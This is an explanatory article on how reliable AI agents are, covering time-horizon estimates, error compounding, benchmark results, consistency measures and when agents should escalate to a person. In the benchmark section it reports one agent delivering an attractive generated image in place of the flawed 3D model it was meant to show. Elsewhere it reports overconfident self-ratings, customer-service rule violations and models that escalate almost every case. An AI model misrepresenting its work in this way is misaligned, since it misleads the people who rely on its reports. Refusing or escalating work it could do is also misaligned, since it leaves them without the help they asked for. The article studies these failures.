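| 80% | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
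| 99% | 15 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.5 minutes | 12 seconds |

The last two rows are estimates rather than measurements, and they could be badly wrong. They still show that a strict reliability requirement sharply shortens the tasks an agent can take on, and that the estimated length depends heavily on which curve is used. A model that can sometimes finish two days of programming work may be reliable only on tasks of a few minutes.

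Measuring the 99 percent horizon directly would take far more short tasks than METR has. By the rule of three, which earlier gave the limits for Utah's prescription reviews, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and many are much too long. Running each one six times doesn't solve the problem, because six successes on one task are weak evidence about how the agent will do on another. The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If it wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in 50, even an agent that never made a mistake would score 98 percent.

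Short tasks also fit the curve badly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes hardly became more difficult for AI as they got longer. This is the range where one would look for a 99 percent horizon, so estimating that horizon from a smooth curve is especially risky.

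Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks help locate the task length at which the strongest models fail half the time, but they don't help measure the 99 percent horizon, which requires hundreds of short tasks.

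### How far to trust the horizons

METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change their rate of growth. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

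The growth rate is the more reliable number, and it can be used to estimate how far the 99 percent horizon lags behind the 50 percent horizon. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years on the half-life model and nearly three on METR's type of curve. These estimates assume that growth continues and that reliability improves along with it, but nobody has measured that improvement at 99 percent.

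METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences, including that very few of the tasks penalize a mistake. An agent that breaks a program during a test can usually try again, but one that sends a supplier the wrong price may not be able to.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's benchmark with figures from inside two AI companies. He put the 80 percent horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how METR measures task length, since an expert may do one of its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed. Naam also raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the 16-minute figure is his own estimate.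 Even so, a gap this large is a reason for concern about using benchmark scores to decide how much freedom to give an agent.

### When errors get repaired

In the p^n model, every error is final, but agents often notice their mistakes. If a program crashes, the agent can read the error message and correct the code. Suppose an agent errs in 1 percent of its steps but fixes nine of every ten errors before they do harm. Only 0.1 percent of its steps then end in a lasting error, the same share as if it made a tenth as many errors and fixed none. Its success rate on a 100-step job rises from 37 to 90 percent.

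METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found signs of this in the records of failed runs. An early version of GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had just failed, while a newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

Agents get this kind of feedback much more often in programming than in office work. A program that doesn't run produces an error message at once, but an email to the wrong supplier sends normally, and nothing prompts the agent to check it. An agent handling the office manager's correspondence would therefore probably fix a smaller share of its mistakes than agents do in programming.

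### When one error leads to another

The model also assumes that steps fail independently. If errors cluster in a few jobs, more jobs succeed than the formula predicts. For example, 100 errors scattered at random across 100 jobs of 100 steps each would spoil about 63 jobs. If all 100 errors fell in ten jobs, perhaps because the agent had misunderstood the instructions for those jobs, the other 90 would succeed.

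An agent's earlier steps stay in the conversation, and it bases later steps on them, so an early mistake can cause later ones. If the agent mistakes a quote for a firm order in step 3, it may reserve the stock in step 10 and send an invoice in step 20. Both actions would be reasonable if the customer had really ordered something, so a person reading only the last step would find nothing wrong.

One way to study this is to give an agent the same kind of task at several lengths, which avoids mixing easy and hard tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs and compared three possible shapes for the decline in success: p^n, a straight line and a threshold. The p^n shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This is decent support for the simple model, though only against those two alternatives.

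The remaining eight combinations showed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failing. A cliff is more dangerous than a steady decline for anyone who relaxes supervision in stages, because it can't be predicted from good results on shorter jobs. A firm that has tested its agent on 20-step jobs should test it again before giving it 60-step ones.

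### Voting on very small steps

If errors spread through the conversation, one remedy is to remove it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. A model that averaged one error per million moves would have only a 35 percent chance of finishing without an error.

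The method has three parts:

- A separate agent handles each move, so it can't be misled by a long history of earlier work.
- The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
- It throws away any response that shows signs of trouble before counting the votes.

Voting is powerful because the chance of error shrinks very quickly as k grows. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes happen to agree, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

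1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

If p is 99 percent, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives a 34 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of four reduces the rate to about one in 100 million and raises the chance to 99 percent. This lead requires about four calls to the model for each move, or more than four million in all. Using all three techniques, Meyerson and colleagues solved the million-step puzzle without an error.

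The independence of the votes matters as much as their number. If the instructions are ambiguous and the model misreads them in the same way 60 percent of the time, the wrong answer will usually win, and a larger k makes this more likely. Isolating the steps also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same idea on this puzzle and on another with sliding pieces, describes a version in which the model sees only the current position and must produce one move. Errors can't build up in its context, but the model can't look back at earlier moves if one of them was wrong.

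The Towers of Hanoi suits this method well because a known procedure gives the correct next move, a few lines of text describe the whole position, and a program can immediately check whether two answers match. Few long jobs have these features. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that depend on what has already been tried. Nobody can divide such a job into steps beforehand, and an agent that doesn't know the history couldn't do it.

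An agent could check some of an office manager's work by repeating it and comparing the results. For example, it could read the total on an invoice five times and stop if the readings differ. Five replies to a supplier are harder to compare because each will be worded differently, so a person or another model has to judge whether they mean the same thing. Even if they do, all five may make the same mistake, such as agreeing to a price that the firm never meant to accept.

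## Finished jobs that are hard to check

When an agent finishes a job, people may not be able to tell quickly whether it did the job well. Spam filters largely avoid this problem because recipients know whether they want a message as soon as they see it.

Suppose the office manager asks an agent to report on which of the firm's suppliers are cheapest. Her request doesn't mention delivery charges or discounts for large orders, so two careful people could rank the suppliers differently and both be right. She can quickly see that the report is tidy and contains a ranking. To check that the prices are correct, she has to go back to the invoices, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid. If the agent overlooked a clause that lets the cheapest supplier raise its prices in March, she may not find out until the increase takes effect.

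Software faults can go unnoticed for just as long. A change to a payroll program may work for months and then miscalculate the first payment that includes a public holiday.

### How long a check takes

A program can check some results by itself. For example, after an agent changes payroll software, tests can compare the wages the software calculates with wages known to be correct. The tests take seconds, and a failed test can stop the change before it affects anyone's pay.

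A check this easy can make even an unreliable agent useful. If the agent succeeds in only a quarter of its attempts, it can try ten times and keep a version that passes, and nobody has to read the versions that fail. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75^10). Real attempts at the same job are rarely independent, though, and tests catch only the kinds of fault somebody thought to test for.

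Other results need a person's judgment, but the person can judge them quickly. A client can tell in seconds whether she likes a logo, and a sound engineer can quickly hear whether an agent has separated a singer's voice from the band.

Checking the supplier report could take about as long as writing it, which is why long documents are risky. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) recounts how the consulting firm Deloitte produced reports in 2025 for government clients in Australia and Canada that turned out to be full of fabrications. Looking up one reference takes a minute, but a long report can contain hundreds of claims, and the false ones look like the true ones.

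The time a check takes determines whether handing over the job saves any time at all. Let the job take a person 1 unit of time, let checking the agent's version take c, and let s be the probability that the agent's version is acceptable. If she redoes every failed job from scratch, she spends on average

c + (1 − s),

which is less than 1 only if c < s. With an agent that is right half the time, checking has to take less than half as long as doing the job. If checking takes as long as doing, she saves nothing however good the agent is, unless she stops checking. (Repairing a failed job is often quicker than redoing it, which makes the condition less strict.)

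### Work that a paying client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that professionals had already completed. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers gathered 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

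The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides, and Scale AI, a data company that helped create the test, reports 94.4 percent agreement between evaluators. Because the evaluators judge the work as a whole, they can accept a design that looks nothing like the professional's.

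When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By mid-2026 the best figure was 4.17 percent. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the test, as saying she didn't expect a rapid jump. Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

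Some of the increase probably came from a better setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at launch. Scale AI's leaderboard does not yet list GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so the best rate today may well be higher.

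If 15.8 percent of an agent's work is acceptable, a client with an 11.5-hour project would do better to do the job herself if checking the agent's version took more than 1.8 hours. If she skipped the check, she would get unacceptable work about five times out of six.

Some failures are much easier to spot than others. Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the failed projects it analysed after the launch, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7 percent, and faulty files in 17.6 percent. In 14.8 percent the parts were inconsistent, as when a house changed its design from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. A program can detect an empty file, but someone has to look carefully to notice that the house has changed. Sehwag gave the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, an error a client would discover only by measuring.

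Newer models' failures can be harder to notice because their work looks better. One project was to make a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was far better than those of earlier models, and only a closer look revealed its flaw, which was that the prongs around the stone were crudely rounded. For another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered. The picture would probably have pleased a client who didn't check the 3D model it was supposed to show, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

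The agents were also no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, whereas on METR's programming tasks success fell as human working time rose. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly and agents still can't do. The office manager therefore can't decide which results to check by how long the job would have taken her.

### Text that needs no editing

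Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a lower standard and much smaller tasks. Bove reports that they gave 41 language models more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks from jobs listed by the US Labor Department. People who had worked in those jobs scored the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits.

By late 2025, models scored at least 7 on about 65 percent of the tasks. They did worse on legal and IT work than on the written tasks that come with construction and maintenance jobs. The chance of scoring a 9, "superior", never exceeded 50 percent. But a task can succeed without a 9, as with a letter confirming a delivery date, so this result doesn't support Bove's conclusion that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job needs several steps, creativity or precision.

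The 65 percent figure is more useful for ordinary office work. If the office manager had an agent write 20 such texts a week, about seven would need changes, and she would have to read all 20 to find them. The researchers estimated that success was rising by up to 11 percentage points a year and that most models would reach between 80 and 95 percent by 2029. At 95 percent, about one of her 20 texts would still need changes each week.

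An experienced reader's score is also a limited test of accuracy. Someone who has worked in purchasing can tell whether a letter to a supplier is clear and polite, but she would have to look up records to know whether the order number in it is right.

### Comparing the result with a hidden answer

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to remove human judgment from scoring. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes more than 1,000 assignments that they built with over 250 professionals in fields that don't involve physical work. An assignment would normally take a person hours to weeks. A program compares the agent's result with a reference answer that the agent can't see, and the agent passes only if everything is correct.

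In July 2026, PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* that the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2 percent of the assignments. On the hardest group it passed 8.6 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none. PYMNTS put the average for all systems on that group at 2.6 percent, but the paper's abstract puts it below 1 percent, perhaps because they describe different versions of the results. More computing didn't solve the problem, as one setup used $630 worth and succeeded only 2.9 percent of the time.

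By late November, scores were much higher than in July. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, covers 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 percent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent. Some of the increase may come from a change in the tasks. Public tasks can also leak into the training data for new models, so the organisers plan to replace them about every six months.

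Snorkel AI also gives a partial-credit score, which was 77.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. If a pass earns full credit, the tasks it failed earned an average of (77.4 − 45.9) / (100 − 45.9), or about 58 percent of the credit. Many of the failures were therefore more than half right. Such work would be harder for an employer to reject than an empty file, because she would have to find the part that was wrong.

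The hidden answer makes scoring fast and consistent, but somebody has to work it out beforehand. An employer with a new job has no such answer, and if she had one, she wouldn't need the agent. Some of the tasks resemble work that a firm could build its own check for. In one, the agent calculates legal fees from a billing register under fixed rules. A firm that does this every month could compare the agent's total with the output of an ordinary program, although that program might make the agent unnecessary.

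### Letting another AI system judge

If people are too slow to judge the work and no reference answer exists, another AI system could judge it. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the freelance projects. It opened the agent's work and the professional's in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers set its acceptance threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3 percent.

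The judge accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent.

If GPT-5.5 did 1,000 such projects, the judge would accept 179, but a human evaluator would accept only about 63. Even if all 63 were among the 179, the other 116 or so, nearly two-thirds of the accepted work, should have failed. A firm that used this judge to decide what to send to clients would therefore send them mostly bad work.

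The Center for AI Safety explains that a judge needs the same skills as the agent it is judging. To discover that the bathroom picture was fake, the judge had to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes, and today's agents are weak at operating such software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer tell whether a new version is better than the last. But a ranking of models doesn't help a client decide whether to accept a particular floor plan.

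The problem affects published tests too. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, shows that some tests of office work use fixed rules for scoring and others use a language model. The second group includes APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks. The best model got about 25 percent of them right in early 2026, according to *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents* (Urwin, 2026). The grading model works from criteria that professionals wrote for each task, which should be easier than judging an entire building design as a client would, but the score's accuracy still depends on how well the model applies those criteria.

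### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI measured how agents did on real work inside the company and published the results in a November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*. The agents succeeded 46 percent of the time on two- to four-hour tasks and 35 percent of the time on four- to eight-hour tasks, at least double the March rate in each case.

An AI system probably judged these successes as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report on which the November one builds, used an "agentic classifier" to decide whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine.

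Checking for an actual outcome is sensible because the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. For example, a log can show whether a training run started. But the exclusions also remove the jobs whose results are hardest to judge. The remaining figures could be accurate and still be a poor guide to work such as a report or research plan, whose value may not be clear for months.

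The September and November reports may also count success differently. In the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, while the November report describes agents as completing tasks "on their own".

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching a training run, 35 percent at launching one and 25 percent at writing inference software, which runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories, with 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29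 percent for building environments for training and testing models.

Technical questions are a good case for less supervision, because a researcher who gets a wrong answer usually finds out when she tries it. There is some evidence for this at OpenAI, where several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them.

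However, agents do not always perform best on the work that is easiest to check. They did worst at writing inference software, which engineers can test by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old version's. A 25 percent success rate may cause little harm if a good test keeps most failures out of use. A plausible but mistaken analysis can do more damage, even though agents succeed at analysis more than twice as often.

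TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some researchers complained of "AI slop" that a person had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. An expert who can recognise bad work gets a lot from an agent even if it often fails, but the poll doesn't show that the same agent could work for someone without that ability.

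### Why the success rates differ so much

| Test | Work | Who judges | Standard | Newest best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | Three human evaluators | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| MIT study | Short text tasks from many jobs | People with experience of the job | Usable without edits | About 65% (late 2025) |
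| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional assignments | Program with a hidden answer | Everything correct | 45.9% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, two- to four-hour tasks | AI research | Probably an AI classifier | Task succeeded | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI, four- to eight-hour tasks | AI research | Probably an AI classifier | Task succeeded | 35% (October 2026) |

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the difference. In results published at about the same time, GPT-5.5 running in Codex passed 26.2 percent of the Berkeley assignments but only 6.3 percent of the freelance projects. The Berkeley researchers needed work that a program could score, whereas the freelance projects include a lot of visual design that only a person can judge. Snorkel AI's site lists a similar gap for GPT-6 Astra, which passed 42.6 percent of the Berkeley tasks and 15.8 percent of those in MBABench 2.0, a test of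 building financial models in spreadsheets.

Naam argues that any test with mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs. This is probably right, and it applies to the Berkeley test despite its realistic assignments. OpenAI's tasks were real work, but the company warns that some of the improvement since March may come from its researchers giving agents different tasks.

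The same work can get a different result under a different standard. MIT's reviewers found about 65 percent of the texts usable but fewer than half superior. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls from 77.4 to 45.9 percent when partial credit doesn't count. GPT-5.5's rate on the freelance projects nearly triples when an AI system replaces the human evaluators.

Better models also matter. On the current Berkeley tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3 percent in Codex and its successor GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent. But the highest rate in the table comes from the oldest models, so later tests don't always show higher rates.

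### What the rates mean for routine work

None of these tests measured the kind of job the office manager would most like to hand over, such as answering a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice. The freelance projects are longer and more varied than most office work, and they exclude any job that requires talking to the client. An agent that scores 15.8 percent on them could still handle invoices very well. OpenAI's tasks are shorter, but the people who assign them are AI experts who presumably know what an agent can do.

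The MIT study comes closest because it used short text tasks from many ordinary jobs. But its result is an average, and the office manager would need the rate for her own task. She could measure it by having the agent answer 100 old supplier questions without seeing the firm's replies. She could then compare the amounts, dates and promises in the two sets of answers, ignoring differences in wording.

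She can also separate out the parts of a job that software can check. Before a reply goes out, a program can confirm that the invoice number exists, the amount matches the firm's records and the payment date matches the contract. But it can't check whether the agent has misunderstood the supplier's complaint. For a simple question about a payment date, those checks cover most of what could go wrong. In a dispute over damaged goods, the reply could accept blame for something the firm didn't do, even if every number is correct.

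## Repeating a success and knowing when to ask

Suppose the office manager's agent answers 90 of her 100 old supplier questions correctly. Before she lets it write to suppliers on its own, she should run the test again, because the agent may get a different 90 right the second time. She would also want to know whether the agent can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong, because it could then ask her about those and answer the rest.

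### Running the same task five times

Most tests of agents run each task once and report the share that succeed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran each task five times. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The Princeton researchers used two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and can change them or issue refunds, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. An earlier team had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

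They then reworded each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and simulated faults such as time-outs in about a fifth of the tool calls. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats. When the agent finished a task, they asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

### A formula for consistency

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats the same task. For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The study's measure of outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

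(2p − 1)².

With five runs, a task can contribute only three different values:

| Successful runs out of five | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

An agent that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves each task 80 percent of the time scores 0.36, even though both are 80 percent accurate.

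The office manager could work with the consistent agent. After some testing, she might learn that it fails on disputes over damaged goods, and she could keep those for herself. She couldn't safely hand any kind of question to the inconsistent agent. Its chance of getting the same question right five times in a row is 0.8^5, or 33 percent.

When a program can check the result, the inconsistent agent is better because it can retry until it succeeds, while the consistent agent will never solve the 20 percent of tasks it fails. Inconsistency is therefore most harmful in work that is hard to check.

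A high score doesn't mean an agent is good, since one that fails every task also scores 1. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a results table from the same project, twelve agents score between 0.52 and 0.72. The most accurate, which gets 74.7 percent of its answers right, scores 0.64, while the least accurate, at 20 percent, scores 0.72.

Even these middling scores somewhat overstate the agents' consistency. With only five runs, some tasks will have the same outcome every time by luck, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. The agent that solves every task 80 percent of the time would average about 0.49. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, and warn that agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than their results suggest.

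Agents also varied in how they reached a result. They tended to choose the same kinds of action between runs but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used varied a lot. An auditor who has approved one run of a task therefore can't assume the next will follow the same steps, even if it ends the same way.

### What two years of better models changed

Rabanser and colleagues combined their measures into an overall reliability score. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

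The overall score probably understates progress somewhat, because most models were already close to the maximum on two of its components, success despite simulated faults and success despite changed formats. Together these make up two-ninths of the total. The separate measures are more informative.

The study calls an agent robust if it keeps succeeding when conditions change. Most models still did well when there were server errors or renamed fields, but several did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This is odd, because a person would understand "end my plan" as easily as "cancel my subscription" but might well fail to finish the task if the database were broken.

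Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers say this is because customer service allows only a few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request often still takes the right one. On the open web, an agent that misreads a question may search for the wrong thing and build on what it finds. The office manager's suppliers will phrase their questions differently, so her test should include several wordings of the same question.

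The newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. An AI judge checked the τ-bench conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The study leaves these results out of its overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

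Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, also improved. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks for which it states 80 percent confidence. Claude models were the best calibrated. On τ-bench, however, every model was still badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had made some progress.

Discrimination means giving higher confidence to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. It generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same and got worse in some of the newest models. These models had become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not at picking out their failures.

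### Is reliability just capability?

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that reliability needs no separate work because it will come as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

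Under the formula, an agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.25 at 75 percent accuracy, so equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency, but it rises to 0.96 at 99 percent. The objection is therefore stronger for narrow jobs that an agent already does almost perfectly than for the tasks in the study. But a consistent agent still makes errors, and high consistency doesn't mean that anyone can predict them.

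The study has limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. It covers two tests, and with only 26 customer-service tasks, each one makes up almost 4 percent of the result. Each test used one harness, and a different harness might have made the same models more or less reliable. An AI judge counted the rule violations and may have made mistakes. Which measures to use and how to average them are partly matters of taste. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

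The main finding is still plausible, but the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability could easily change with other tasks. The researchers advise demanding more reliability as an agent gets more autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is not acceptable when it works unsupervised.

### When asking is worth the trouble

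An agent that is right 90 percent of the time could still do most of its work alone if it handed a person the cases it was likely to get wrong. The theory is much older than AI agents. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow studied machines that recognise characters, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits him with one of the first analyses of the trade-off between errors and rejecting doubtful cases.

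*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for a choice between two categories. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining to answer, the system should answer only when one category has a probability above 80 percent. The simple spam filter described earlier used a similar threshold but had to put every message in one folder or the other.

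DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to language models. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of asking a person. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, so the agent should act when

(1 − p) × E < A,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − A/E.

If the office manager needs 2 minutes to answer the agent's question and 20 minutes to sort out a wrong reply, the agent should act without asking when it has more than a 90 percent chance of being right. If a wrong reply takes her 200 minutes to sort out, the threshold is 99 percent. The rule assumes that she always answers correctly and that the agent knows in advance how long an error would take to sort out.

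### Which 200 requests to pass on

Suppose the agent receives 1,000 requests and would get 900 of them right. It passes 200 to the office manager and handles the other 800 alone. If each question takes 2 minutes and each error takes 20, the total time depends on which 200 it chooses.

| Requests passed to a person | Errors among them | Errors in the automated cases | Automated cases that are wrong | Total cost |
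|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 2,000 minutes |
| 200 at random | 20 | 80 of 800 | 10% | 2,000 minutes |
| 200 that hold 80 of the errors | 80 | 20 of 800 | 2.5% | 800 minutes |
| All 1,000 | 100 | None | – | 2,000 minutes |

Escalating at random has no benefit here. The office manager spends 400 minutes answering questions, which prevents 20 errors that would have taken her 400 minutes to repair. The share of automated replies that are wrong stays at 10 percent. If the agent chooses well when to ask, she answers the same number of questions, but the total time she spends on questions and repairs falls by 60 percent.

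Good calibration alone doesn't help the agent choose between requests. If an agent is right 90 percent of the time and states 90 percent confidence for every request, it is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence is always the same, it can only pick 200 requests at random.

Suppose an agent states 95 percent confidence for the 200 riskier requests and 99 percent for the other 800. It is overconfident, because it gets only 60 percent of the risky ones right and 97.5 percent of the rest. But if the office manager takes the 200 requests with the lowest confidence, she still catches 80 of the 100 errors.

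Calibration matters when she uses a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 90 percent, this overconfident agent would never ask her anything. *The Data Replication Method* cites earlier work in which Chow's rule did badly because the probability estimates were far off. Once she sees from past results that the agent is right only 60 percent of the time when it states 95 percent, she can raise the threshold to correct the problem.

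No such correction works for the agent that always states 90 percent. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the usual ways of recalibrating a model change its confidence scores but rarely how they rank the cases, and that ranking determines which cases go to a person.

The Princeton study measures discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The overconfident agent in this example would score about 0.83 if a tie counts as half.

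### How well agents pick out their own failures

In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases it is most confident about. The share of cases it answers is called its coverage. In the example above, reducing coverage from 100 to 80 percent raises accuracy from 90 to 97.5 percent. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) takes the related term "selective classifier" from a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

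Rabanser and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for each model. On GAIA, most models became somewhat more accurate when they skipped the tasks on which their confidence was lowest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well. On τ-bench, most did no better than if they had skipped tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had any real ability to pick out their failures, and it was modest.

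This result fits poorly with the study's other finding that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench. Both could be true if most models started near chance and only a few have improved much, but 26 tasks are too few to tell. For an agent that handles customers, the row with random escalation is the safer assumption until the firm's own records show that the agent escalates better than chance.

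Another problem is that the researchers asked for the confidence ratings after the agent had finished, when any refund had already gone through. They relied on the agent's own ratings because ordinary users of the leading models can't see the internal probabilities and can only ask the model for a number. To escalate, an agent needs a good estimate before it acts, and the study didn't test whether agents can provide one.

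### The same rule, very different thresholds

Models also differ widely in how readily they ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. For each case, the researchers first told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. The model then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. This let the researchers estimate the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act or escalate.

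For GPT-5-mini this point was 53 percent, so it usually acted even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91 percent. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100 percent, so they would probably have escalated most cases even with perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its estimate of its own accuracy predicted its threshold.

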